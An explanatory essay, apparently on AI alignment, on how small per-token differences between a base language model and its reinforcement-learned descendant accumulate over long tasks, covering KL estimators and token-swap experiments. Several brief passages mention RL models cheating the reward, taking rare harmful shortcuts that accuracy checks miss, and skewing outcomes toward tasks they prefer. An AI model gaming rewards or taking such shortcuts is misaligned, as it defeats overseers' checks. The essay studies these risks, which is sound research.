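# How small per-step differences between a base model and its reinforcement-learned descendant add up over long tasks

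## Base models, RL descendants and the argument from small updates

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text, which yields a base model, and then to do useful work. Much of this second stage now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training uses a reward to make successful attempts more likely. The resulting model is the base model's RL descendant. The two models can assign almost the same probabilities to the next word at most points in a text and still differ widely in how often they solve a hard problem. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found this for several models on competition mathematics.

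Suppose a base model and its RL descendant get the same programming problem, and a solution takes 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Suppose also that after any given text, their next-token probabilities are so close that one shared random draw would give both models the same token 999 times in 1,000. Over 5,000 tokens, they would choose different tokens in about five places. All five differences may be harmless, such as a synonym, a comma or a variable name. But with the same average difference per token, one of the five could be the word "Wait", after which one model rechecks its code and finds the bug while the other submits the code as it stands.

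### How a model generates text, and what RL changes

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how a language model generates text. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called autoregressive generation, and it makes every sampled token part of the input for all later tokens.

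In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next token or action, given everything so far. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) applies the term to whole answers, where the policy takes a prompt and returns a distribution over complete outputs. The two usages describe the same model at different levels of detail. The state is the situation from which the policy acts. Language-model training conventionally treats the state as just the context window, the string of tokens so far, and *RL in Name Only?* examines this convention critically. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt from the prompt to the end.

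In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, for instance against a known solution. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of complete responses independently, and each response receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 or −1 if not. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct and wrong answers receive 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct responses are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the incorrect responses less likely. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, a decisive step and an irrelevant remark in the same correct response get about the same credit.

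Many recipes also keep the policy close to a fixed reference, often the model from which training began. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* both give the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient times the divergence from the reference policy. Other recipes drop this penalty.

An agent adds an environment to the loop. The model writes a response containing, for example, a search query. A search engine returns documents, which are added to the context, and the model continues from there. One response and one reply make a turn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports on a model with 0.8 billion parameters trained this way with GRPO. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, six of which were not used in training, its average exact-match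 rate rose from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307. An agent's state includes both the text and the condition of the environment, such as the files the agent has edited and the messages it has sent. Neither the base model nor its descendant assigns the probabilities of the environment's replies, but the wording of a query determines which documents come back.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

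In a state where only two tokens are possible, "Done" and "Wait", the base model's distribution P might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the RL descendant's distribution R gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability | 0.100 |
| KL(R‖P) | Sum over tokens of R × ln(R/P) | 0.044 nats |
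| KL(P‖R) | Sum over tokens of P × ln(P/R) | 0.037 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Average of KL(P‖M) and KL(R‖M), where M is the midpoint of P and R | 0.010 nats |

Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is also the lowest rate at which the two models' draws can disagree, however the models share randomness. That rate is one draw in ten here and one in a thousand in the programming example.

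The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log of the ratio between two models' probabilities. The descendant gives "Wait" twice the base model's probability, a log ratio of 0.69, and gives "Done" slightly less than the base model does, a log ratio of −0.12. Weighting these by how often the descendant samples each token yields 0.044 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models changes the result, so the order must be stated; training penalties usually put the trained policy first. KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the first distribution gives some probability to a token that has zero probability under the second.

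The Qwen Pilot Team chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly to avoid these features. It is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), and stays finite when one model excludes a token. The last property mattered because the team compared distributions from which the sampling procedure had already cut the unlikely tokens.

All these measures also apply to whole trajectories, with the sum running over every possible sequence instead of every possible token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the choice above came up twice with the same probabilities, the base model would produce "Wait" both times with probability 0.01 and the descendant with probability 0.04, so the ratio between them would grow from two for each token to four for the sequence.

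Per-token comparisons give both models the same preceding text at every position. The Qwen Pilot Team took responses that the RL model had generated and computed both models' next-token distributions after each prefix. In actual use, each model continues from its own earlier output, so the two would not face the same state at every position.

### The small-update argument

The small-update argument holds that RL changes a model too little to move it far from its pretrained dispositions, such as its tendencies to recheck work, refuse harmful requests, or cut corners when unobserved. The argument has four premises, but its defenders tend to state one or two and leave the others implicit.

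1. *The average per-token difference between the base model and its RL descendant is small.* An average can hide its own make-up, since a slight shift at every token and a large shift at a few tokens may give the same figure. Measurements of where RL changes the probabilities bear on this premise.

2. *So the two models' distributions over trajectories are close.* This is partly a matter of arithmetic, namely how thousands of per-token divergences combine. It also depends on whether training imposes a KL budget, a cap on the divergence, and on whether the cap applies to each token or to the whole episode.

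3. *So the two models reach similar states and similar results.* The theory of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert and may stray into situations that the expert never demonstrated, addresses this step directly. So does evidence on whether language models recover from their own mistakes.

4. *So dispositions seen in the base model, or in short chats, carry over to long tasks.* The most direct test is to compare agents before and after RL over many turns.

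### Who relies on it

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best experimental support for the first premise in *RL's Razor*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some runs used RL, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. For the same gain on the new task, the RL runs lost much less of the model's earlier skill on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted this forgetting under both methods. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting for the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment where training could run to convergence.

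The explanation in *RL's Razor* gives the small-update argument much of its appeal. RL learns from the model's own samples, so it can strengthen only outputs that already have a noticeable probability. When many policies would solve the task equally well, training tends to settle on one close to the starting model, and Shenfeld and colleagues saw this without any explicit KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* offers a similar conjecture for a different finding, that RL alters only a small share of a model's parameters. But altering a few parameters can still change the output probabilities a lot, so the two findings need separate evidence. *RL's Razor* also claims less than the small-update argument requires. It concerns lost skills on standard benchmarks, and its starting language model had already undergone instruction training.

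*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the fullest statement of the step to dispositions. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain what users see. They expect the pretrained characters to account more completely for a model's behaviour the less it learns during RL and the more of its computation it inherits from the base model. They cite some evidence from inside the models. Features that interpretability researchers extract from a pretrained model usually carry over to its post-trained version, and the direction in a model's internal activity that marks Assistant-like behaviour already exists before post-training. Their impression is that the persona model did not become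 a worse predictor during 2025, although developers substantially scaled up post-training that year.

Marks and colleagues hedge all of this. They say it is poorly understood how far post-training only draws out what the base model already contains, and they expect the argument from small updates to weaken as RL grows. They also report a disposition that the base model lacks. When a text describes a coin flip that decides between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it disfavours, the trained model gives more probability to the outcome that leads to the preferred task, while its base model typically stays near even odds. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* goes further, arguing that although weak RL may look like a choice among human-like characters, strong RL does not fit that description.

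Other writers accept that the update is small but do not find this reassuring. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, estimates that RLVR could take half of all training compute and still supply only about 0.01% of the information a model learns in training. He nevertheless expects RL to dilute whatever decency the model picked up from human text, and he thinks it is a bad sign that such a small contribution already causes visible misbehaviour. One commenter on his post added that goals may take very few bits to specify, in which case the amount of information learned is weak evidence about them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, is optimistic because of how current systems behave. They seem to him nice and somewhat naive, and he thinks that aligning them with their users' intentions is basically happening.

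A forum post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, comes closest to arguing that small updates lead to unsurprising actions. Its author traces how RL algorithms came to limit the change in a policy's action probabilities at each update. The author suggests that a model trained under such limits should rarely hit on a bizarre plan unless similar plans have already succeeded for it in training, but concedes that the limits apply to actions, when ideally they would apply to changes in outcomes. One reply illustrates this problem with the example that a penalty on changes in action probabilities may keep every sentence natural while the paragraphs lead smoothly to a plan for cheating the reward.

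### Two kinds of accumulation

The limits in that post concern how changes accumulate over training. Each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, so a thousand small, permitted changes can add up to a large one unless something also ties the policy to a fixed reference. Differences also accumulate along a rollout after training, when the model's parameters are frozen, because each sampled token changes the state from which the next one is sampled. A comparison between the base model and the finished RL descendant includes the effect of every update, but not the effect of thousands of steps in a single attempt.

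An example from Byrnes illustrates the second effect, although its per-step change is large. Suppose a problem requires 20 right moves in a row, and RL raises the chance of each from 10% to 95%. The base model then has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving the problem, while its RL descendant has about a 36% chance.

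## How per-token divergence adds up to trajectory divergence

The second premise of the small-update argument is that a small difference per token implies a small difference between whole trajectories. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the trajectory KL exactly equals the sum of the per-token KLs, averaged over trajectories sampled from one of the two models. However, papers report KL under so many conventions that multiplying a published figure by a response length often gives the wrong total.

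### The chain rule, step by step

Consider an agent that works for two turns. Let s₁ be the prompt, a₁ the model's first response and o₁ the environment's reply. The state s₂ consists of all three, and the second turn starts from there. Write R for the probabilities that the RL descendant assigns, P for the base model's and E for the environment's. The probability of the whole trajectory is then a product of four terms under each model, where the vertical bar means "given":

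R(trajectory) = R(a₁ | s₁) × E(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × R(a₂ | s₂) × E(o₂ | s₂, a₂)

P(trajectory) = P(a₁ | s₁) × E(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × E(o₂ | s₂, a₂)

The environment terms are the same in both lines. A search engine that receives a given query after a given history returns each set of documents with the same probability, whichever model wrote the query. These terms therefore cancel when one line is divided by the other, and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

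ln [R(trajectory) / P(trajectory)] = ln [R(a₁ | s₁) / P(a₁ | s₁)] + ln [R(a₂ | s₂) / P(a₂ | s₂)]

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so each term on the right splits again into one log ratio per token. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, define the probability of an agent's trajectory as a product over the tokens the agent writes.

The last step is to average over the descendant's own trajectories. In any one state, the average log ratio over the tokens that the descendant might sample is, by definition, the per-token KL in that state. Averaging this over the states that the descendant reaches at position t, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule:

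KL(R‖P) over trajectories = Σₜ average over R's states sₜ of KL(R(· | sₜ) ‖ P(· | sₜ))

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the rule for plain text without using approximations or assuming that tokens are independent.

The environment's E terms cancel in the ratio, but the environment still affects the average because its replies help determine which states the agent reaches. The E terms cancel only if both models run in the same environment. If one model works with different tools, the terms differ and stay in the ratio.

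For an agent, the sum should exclude tokens from tool outputs, such as retrieved web pages, because neither model wrote them, even though both can compute their probabilities. Counting them also distorts per-token averages. If an agent writes 500 tokens with a total KL of 5 nats and reads 9,500 tokens of documents, the average is 0.01 nats per written token but 0.0005 nats per token of context.

### What 10 nats means

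At an average of 0.001 nats per token, the trajectory KL is 0.1 nats over 100 tokens, 10 nats over 10,000 and 1,000 nats over a million. A rate that looks negligible in a short chat therefore produces a large total over a long task if it stays the same, but it may not stay the same. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their RL descendants on mathematics problems and found that the per-token KL peaked in the first two tokens of the response and was small after that. With that pattern, an average taken from short responses would overstate the rate in long ones. An agent could show the opposite pattern if long tasks lead it into states where the two models disagree more.

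A trajectory KL of 10 nats is an average log ratio. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the descendant's trajectories are, as a geometric mean, about 22,000 times as likely under the descendant as under the base model. A single trajectory can be far from that mean. In the earlier choice between "Done" and "Wait", the descendant writes "Wait" with probability 0.2 and the base model with probability 0.1. Each such choice adds 0.044 nats to the KL, so 225 of them add 10. But the log ratio over 225 choices has a standard deviation of about 4.9 nats, so ratios as low as 170 or as high as 2.8 million are common. A mean of about 10 can also come from rare extremes, for example if 99% of trajectories have a log ratio near zero and 1% have a log ratio of 1,000.

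The total KL also doesn't measure whether the changed choices matter, since a change in which synonym the model picks can add as many nats as a change in whether it rechecks its work. Separate theorems address how far the model's states shift for a given trajectory KL.

Sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer produces what *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model. The paper shows that, among distributions that are always right, this one is the closest to the base model in KL. Filtering multiplies the probability of every correct response by one divided by the base model's success rate. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the factor is 100 and the trajectory KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whether solutions take 100 tokens or 10,000. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages only 0.00046 nats per token, even though the success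 rate rises from 1% to 100%.

### Direction, prefixes and prompts

The direction of the KL also determines which model's prefixes to use in the sum. KL(R‖P) over trajectories uses prefixes from the RL descendant, and KL(P‖R) uses prefixes from the base model. Suppose that the two models agree completely after "Done", but that after "Wait" the KL(R‖P) of their next-token distributions is 0.5 nats. The descendant writes "Wait" one time in five, so the second token adds 0.1 nats to the 0.044 from the first, and the trajectory KL is 0.144. The base model writes "Wait" one time in ten, so using its prefixes would give 0.094. That figure is a valid comparison of next-token distributions, but it is not the trajectory KL in either direction. The error is larger when RL has made the descendant often enter a situation that the base model almost never enters.

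Wang and colleagues computed both directions on both models' responses, and the peak at the opening appeared in both sets. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used RL to reduce false claims in long answers, computed KL(P‖R) on the starting model's responses and KL(R‖P) on the trained model's, so each direction had the right prefixes. But it averaged only over the tokens of checkable details such as names, dates and citations. On the starting model's responses, the average was 0.0127 nats per token for correct details and higher for false ones. Multiplying 0.0127 by the length of a response would mean assuming that the models diverge as much on ordinary prose as on names and dates.

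KL divergence can differ without limit between its two directions. The divergence between the filtered model above and the base model is 4.6 nats in one direction and infinite in the other, because the filtered model gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base model often produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* finds the same asymmetry in training with a KL penalty. As the penalty coefficient shrinks, the divergence between the best policy and the filtered model approaches zero in one direction but stays infinite in the other at every positive coefficient.

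Trajectory KL also depends on the prompts it is measured on. It is usually averaged over a set of prompts, which in training logs come from the training tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that these are the wrong prompts for predicting lost skills. They trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO's KL penalty, which applies to prompts from the current task, slowed learning of that task and did not prevent forgetting of earlier ones. Their bound on forgetting instead uses the KL on the earlier tasks' prompts, measured over the older policy's responses.

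This qualifies the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting well. Both findings can hold, because when several runs learn the same task, those that move further on it may also move further elsewhere, which would make the new-task KL a good way to rank runs by forgetting. But it doesn't measure the KL on other prompts, and Luo and colleagues accept it as a proxy only where the old and new tasks are similar.

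How well an RL-trained model performs can depend on the prompt format. Wang and colleagues tested an RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B, an open model, on 500 competition problems, with and without supplying the first tokens of its answer. In the prompt format used in training, accuracy was 89.7% without these tokens and 89.8% with them. In a second format, the tokens raised accuracy from 54.3% to 92.4%. Apparently RL had taught the model to start its answers well only in the first format, so a KL measured in the second could miss much of what training changed.

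### Truncated sampling

Many systems sample from a truncated version of a model's distribution, and the truncation setting can greatly change the KL between two models. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. The base model gives "Done" a probability of 0.9 and the descendant gives it 0.8, so KL(R‖P) is 0.044 nats without truncation. With p = 0.85, the base model keeps only "Done", but the descendant must keep "Wait" as well. KL(R‖P) is then infinite, because the descendant sometimes writes "Wait" and the truncated base model never does. With p = 0.75, both models keep only "Done", and the KL is zero.

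KL can be computed over the full vocabulary to compare the models themselves, or over the truncated distributions to compare the systems that people run. Either can be appropriate, but the chain rule applies only when the states and probabilities come from the same distribution. For instance, summing full-vocabulary KLs along truncated rollouts only approximates the trajectory KL of the untruncated models.

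### Estimates from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so every reported trajectory KL is an estimate from samples. The simplest method samples responses from the descendant and adds up the log ratios of the sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare this estimator, K1, with a common alternative, K3. If r is the base model's probability for the sampled token divided by the descendant's, K1 is −ln r and K3 is r − 1 − ln r. For the choice between "Done" and "Wait", the two estimators give the following values in nats.

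| Estimate from one sampled token | If "Done" | If "Wait" | Average over the descendant's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.044 |
| K1 with negative values set to zero | 0 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| K3 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.044 |
| Exact KL over both tokens | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

K1 is right on average, but here it is negative four times out of five, which a true KL never is. Setting the negative values to zero triples the estimate, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns against this step for the same reason. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, but r, and therefore K3, becomes very large when the descendant samples something to which the base model assigns a much higher probability.

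Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed this in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts. K1 gave a mean of 6.76 nats per response, with a standard deviation of 0.16 using one response per prompt. The K3 formula, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3 is unbiased in theory, and they attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. Their own estimator samples the prefixes but computes the exact KL at each position over the whole vocabulary. It also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and it adds little computation because the models compute all those probabilities anyway.

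A training recipe with a KL penalty may not penalize the trajectory KL, even if its estimator measures the KL correctly. When an update changes the policy, the trajectory KL changes both because the token probabilities in each state change and because the policy reaches different states. Adding K3 directly to the training loss, as GRPO does, omits the second effect. Its average gradient is also that of the per-token KL(P‖R) in the descendant's states, rather than the intended KL(R‖P). K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it penalizes nothing. Of the four combinations of estimator and placement that Shah and colleagues examined, only subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient for the trajectory KL. In their experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct gradients led to better results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

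The samples in a training log can also be out of date. Developers often generate a large batch of responses and then make several updates from it, so the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being compared. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by weighting the K3 estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older one's. Some logs use the older policy as the reference, so their KL does not measure the distance from the base model. According to the RLHF Book, recent recipes for agents tend to drop the penalty towards the starting model and instead control the drift from the policy that generated the responses.

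### Averages per token and per response

Suppose a test set yields two responses. One has 100 tokens at an average of 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 1 nat. The other has 10,000 tokens at an average of 0.0005 nats per token, for a total of 5 nats. The mean trajectory KL is 3 nats. Multiplying the mean length, 5,050 tokens, by the mean of the two per-token rates, 0.00525 nats, gives 26.5 nats, which is almost nine times too much.

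The mistake is to give both rates equal weight when one comes from a hundred times as many tokens. Pooling all the tokens first gives 6 nats over 10,100 tokens, or about 0.0006 nats per token, and multiplying that by the mean length gives the correct 3 nats. Multiplying the unweighted mean rate by the mean length gives too high a result when longer responses have lower rates and too low a result when they have higher ones. The first case is plausible for reasoning models, given the peak at the opening that Wang and colleagues found.

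Papers use both kinds of average. *Features as Rewards* averages within each response, then across responses. Luo and colleagues average over a fixed number of positions, so multiplying by that number gives the trajectory KL. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, divides its estimate by the response length but describes the result as equivalent to a KL estimate for a single trajectory. For a 1,000-token response, the divided estimate is 1,000 times smaller than the trajectory estimate.

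Adding up a curve of KL by position can also give the wrong result. If the average at each position includes only the responses still running, the sum for the two responses above is 5.5 nats. Counting the finished response as zero at every later position gives the correct value of 3.

### Figures from RL runs

The RLHF Book describes the log of a GRPO run that started directly from the base model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million task attempts, the reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated. The run had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the KL stopped rising steadily. This mildly supports the idea that RL stays near its starting point without one. But the lecture does not state the response length, which is needed to convert the curve between nats per token and nats per response. The lecture's sample code sums the log ratios over each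 response, while other software may log an average.

Amini and colleagues measured a true trajectory KL of 6.76 nats, though their GPT-2 model learned from ranked pairs of reviews rather than by RL. GPT-2 handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the average was at least 0.0066 nats per token. They also trained GPT-2 by RL on the same task with penalties of different strengths, and some of those models stayed below 5 nats per response.

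For reasoning models, the results of Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the trajectory KL. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics with GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty and at most 4,096 tokens per response. RL raised the probability of one opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Grouping all possible responses by whether they begin with this opening cannot increase the KL divergence, so the trajectory KL is at least the KL between the two grouped distributions, which is 0.68 nats for Olmo and 1.20 for Qwen.

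Averaged over 4,096 tokens, Olmo's 0.68 nats would be only 0.00017 nats per token, although they reflect a large change in how the model begins. The true total could be much higher. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token would look like zero on a plot scaled to the opening peak, but over the remaining tokens it would add 4.1 nats, six times the minimum from the opening.

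## Where reinforcement learning changes next-token probabilities

An average difference of 0.001 nats per token between two models can be spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, every token might contribute 0.001 nats, or ten tokens might contribute 0.1 nats each and the rest nothing. By the chain rule, both patterns give a trajectory KL of 1 nat. In the first, the two models have almost the same odds at every choice. In the second, the RL descendant behaves like the base model except at ten tokens, where its odds are clearly different. Measurements on models trained for mathematics fit the second pattern much better.

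### A few large differences

The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (ICLR 2026). The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL descendants. One was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains the policy fairly strictly, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant that has no KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability by a larger factor. The models answered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), each problem 32 times. At every position in the RL model's answers, the team measured the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the base and RL models' next-token distributions.

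On the 2024 exam, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO changed more positions and also gained more accuracy, reaching 44.8% against SimpleRL's 25.5%. To isolate the effect of the update limit, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, once with a stricter limit and once with a looser one. The stricter limit left fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger. A strict limit on each update therefore does not guarantee that every difference in the finished model is small.

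The pattern also appeared in Mistral-Small-24B, in Qwen3-8B after a longer training run, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across checkpoints from one run, divergence rose throughout training. It rose fastest at the positions where it was already highest, while most positions barely changed.

On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the answer and stops. Individual responses also had spikes throughout. Large differences often occurred at function words and words that steer the reasoning, but seldom at numerals and operators. The word alone does not reliably predict divergence, since "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

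Even where the models differed strongly, RL mostly reordered the base model's top candidates. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01. This supports the small-update argument for single tokens. It is weaker evidence about whole responses, because the base model would make a given series of ten choices, each with a probability of 0.2, only about once in ten million attempts.

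### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few large differences cause the gain in accuracy, the team used both models to generate each response, with one writing by default. At each position, the software compared the two models' next-token distributions and sampled the token from the other model if the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. The default model then continued from the altered text. The team could also cap the number of swaps and let the default model finish alone.

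The table gives the average number of swaps per response that brought accuracy to about the other model's level, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Exam and recipe | Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base into RL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
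| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base into RL | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base into RL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base into RL | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

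Without a cap on swaps, inserting RL tokens into base responses creates a hybrid with all of RL's large changes to the base model and none of the small ones. This hybrid matches the RL model's accuracy, and on AIME 2025 the SimpleRL version exceeds it. Inserting base tokens into RL responses does the opposite, keeping the small changes and removing the large ones, and accuracy falls to the base model's level or slightly below. So on these exams, almost all of the gain comes from the few large changes.

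Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more token swaps, and no single token accounts for the gain. The first few swaps already had a measurable effect, even though the default model wrote everything after them. Most of the substitutes were plausible, and many would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, so someone comparing the models' choices one at a time could easily miss the ones that affect accuracy.

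DAPO required seven times as many tokens as SimpleRL on AIME 2024, because the required tokens made up about twice as large a share of its responses and the responses were longer. The counts and shares imply roughly 3,600 tokens per response for DAPO and 1,000 for SimpleRL. The exam results do not establish whether a similar share would apply to an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, but if it did, the base model and its reinforcement-learned descendant would make different choices at several thousand points.

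The team also tried using the finding in training by weighting tokens according to how much recent updates had changed their probabilities. Across three mathematics benchmarks, giving extra weight to the most changed tokens raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving it to the least changed tokens raised accuracy almost as much, to 44.9%. The swaps are therefore much better evidence than this experiment that a few tokens account for the gain.

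### What the small differences could still add up to

In these experiments, a difference is "small" if its JS divergence is below a threshold, which the team set between 0.03 and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the recipe, exam and direction. Sizeable shifts can fall below these thresholds. If the base model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 and "Done" the rest, and the RL model doubles the probability of "Wait", the JS divergence is only 0.01. The RL model would have to raise that probability to nearly 0.3 for a divergence of 0.03, and to about 0.45 for a divergence of 0.08. For Mistral-Small-24B, the team set the threshold for inserting RL tokens at 0.002, so many more differences count as large.

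An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* bounds what the differences below the threshold can add up to. If the software swaps wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold ε, then the trajectory KL from the hybrid to the model that supplies the swapped tokens is at most

ε × the expected number of unswapped tokens

The bound for JS divergence has the same form. In the first experiment in the table, the threshold was 0.03 and a response had about 900 unswapped tokens, so the bound is about 27. But JS divergence cannot exceed 0.69, even between two models that have no response in common, so the bound does not rule out that the hybrid and the RL model write almost entirely different responses. It would rule this out only if the average divergence at the unswapped positions were below about 0.0008.

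The team expects the true average to be far below the threshold when the two models are already close, which is plausible given how many positions are near zero. The theorem also weights the two models by how likely each is to reach a given prefix, while the experiments weighted them equally. The weighted divergence is never more than twice the ordinary one, so correcting for this difference would at most double the bound. The match in accuracy is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from a proof that the trajectories are close.

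Truncated sampling could also hide differences. The team generated answers with top-p sampling at 0.7 and usually computed divergences on the truncated distributions. When it repeated the measurements with estimates of the full distributions and with top-p values of 0.8 and 0.9, divergence stayed near zero at most positions, so truncation probably doesn't explain the low values. But the answers for the full-distribution check still came from truncated sampling, so they leave out states that the models reach only through unlikely tokens.

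Accuracy is also insensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose RL raises the probability of a harmful shortcut from zero to 1% at certain points in a task. The JS divergence at each point is only about 0.0035, well below the thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B. A model that samples from its full distribution and meets 300 such points has a 95% chance of taking the shortcut at least once. With top-p at 0.7, the model would never take the shortcut, and the measured divergence would be zero. Scoring swaps only by the final answer would probably miss such a change, because most answers would stay the same. The experiments therefore show where the gain in mathematical accuracy arises, but they do not show that small differences are harmless for other dispositions.

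### RL's Razor

RL may change so little because it tends to settle on a solution close to the starting model, a tendency Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Each update of a basic policy-gradient method then has two steps. It reweights the current policy's samples towards the correct ones, which gives the closest distribution that is always correct, and then moves the policy towards that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among the always-correct policies the model can represent, repeating these steps leads to the one with the smallest KL(R‖P), where R is the trained policy and P the starting one. The proof assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family and that at least one of them is always correct. Neural networks do not generally satisfy the first assumption, so the theorem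 explains the tendency but does not guarantee this result for a particular run.

If the model could represent any distribution, the process would end at the filtered model, which is the base model with all wrong responses discarded. Its next-token probabilities follow a simple rule:

new probability of a token = old probability × (success rate after the token ÷ success rate before it)

Both success rates are the base model's. Suppose the base model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1, and solves the problem 60% of the time after "Wait" and 10% of the time after "Done". Its success rate before the choice is 15%, so the filtered model raises the probability of "Wait" to 0.4. If choosing between two synonyms doesn't affect the success rate, their probabilities stay the same. A model close to this ideal would differ from the base model mainly at the choices that affect success, much as the Qwen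 Pilot Team observed. Actual GRPO training is less precise because it gives every token in a response about the same credit.

The same reasoning also covers gains that stop short of perfect accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) works out the closest policy to the base model at any given success rate. Raising the success rate on a problem from z to α requires a trajectory KL(R‖P) of at least

α ln(α/z) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − z))

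DAPO's improvement on AIME 2024, from 8.2% to 44.8%, implies a KL divergence of at least 0.48 nats from the starting model. Calculating this minimum separately for each problem and averaging the results could only raise it. Spread over 3,600 tokens, the 0.48-nat minimum is about 0.00013 nats per token.

### How Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea

The RL's Razor experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(P‖R), the opposite direction from the theorem. *Denser ≠ Better* points out this difference and derives a counterpart of its own theorem for KL(P‖R). The direction matters because KL(P‖R) is infinite for the filtered model. Trained models don't quite reach that limit, so their KL(P‖R) stays finite, but the theorem alone does not explain why it should predict forgetting.

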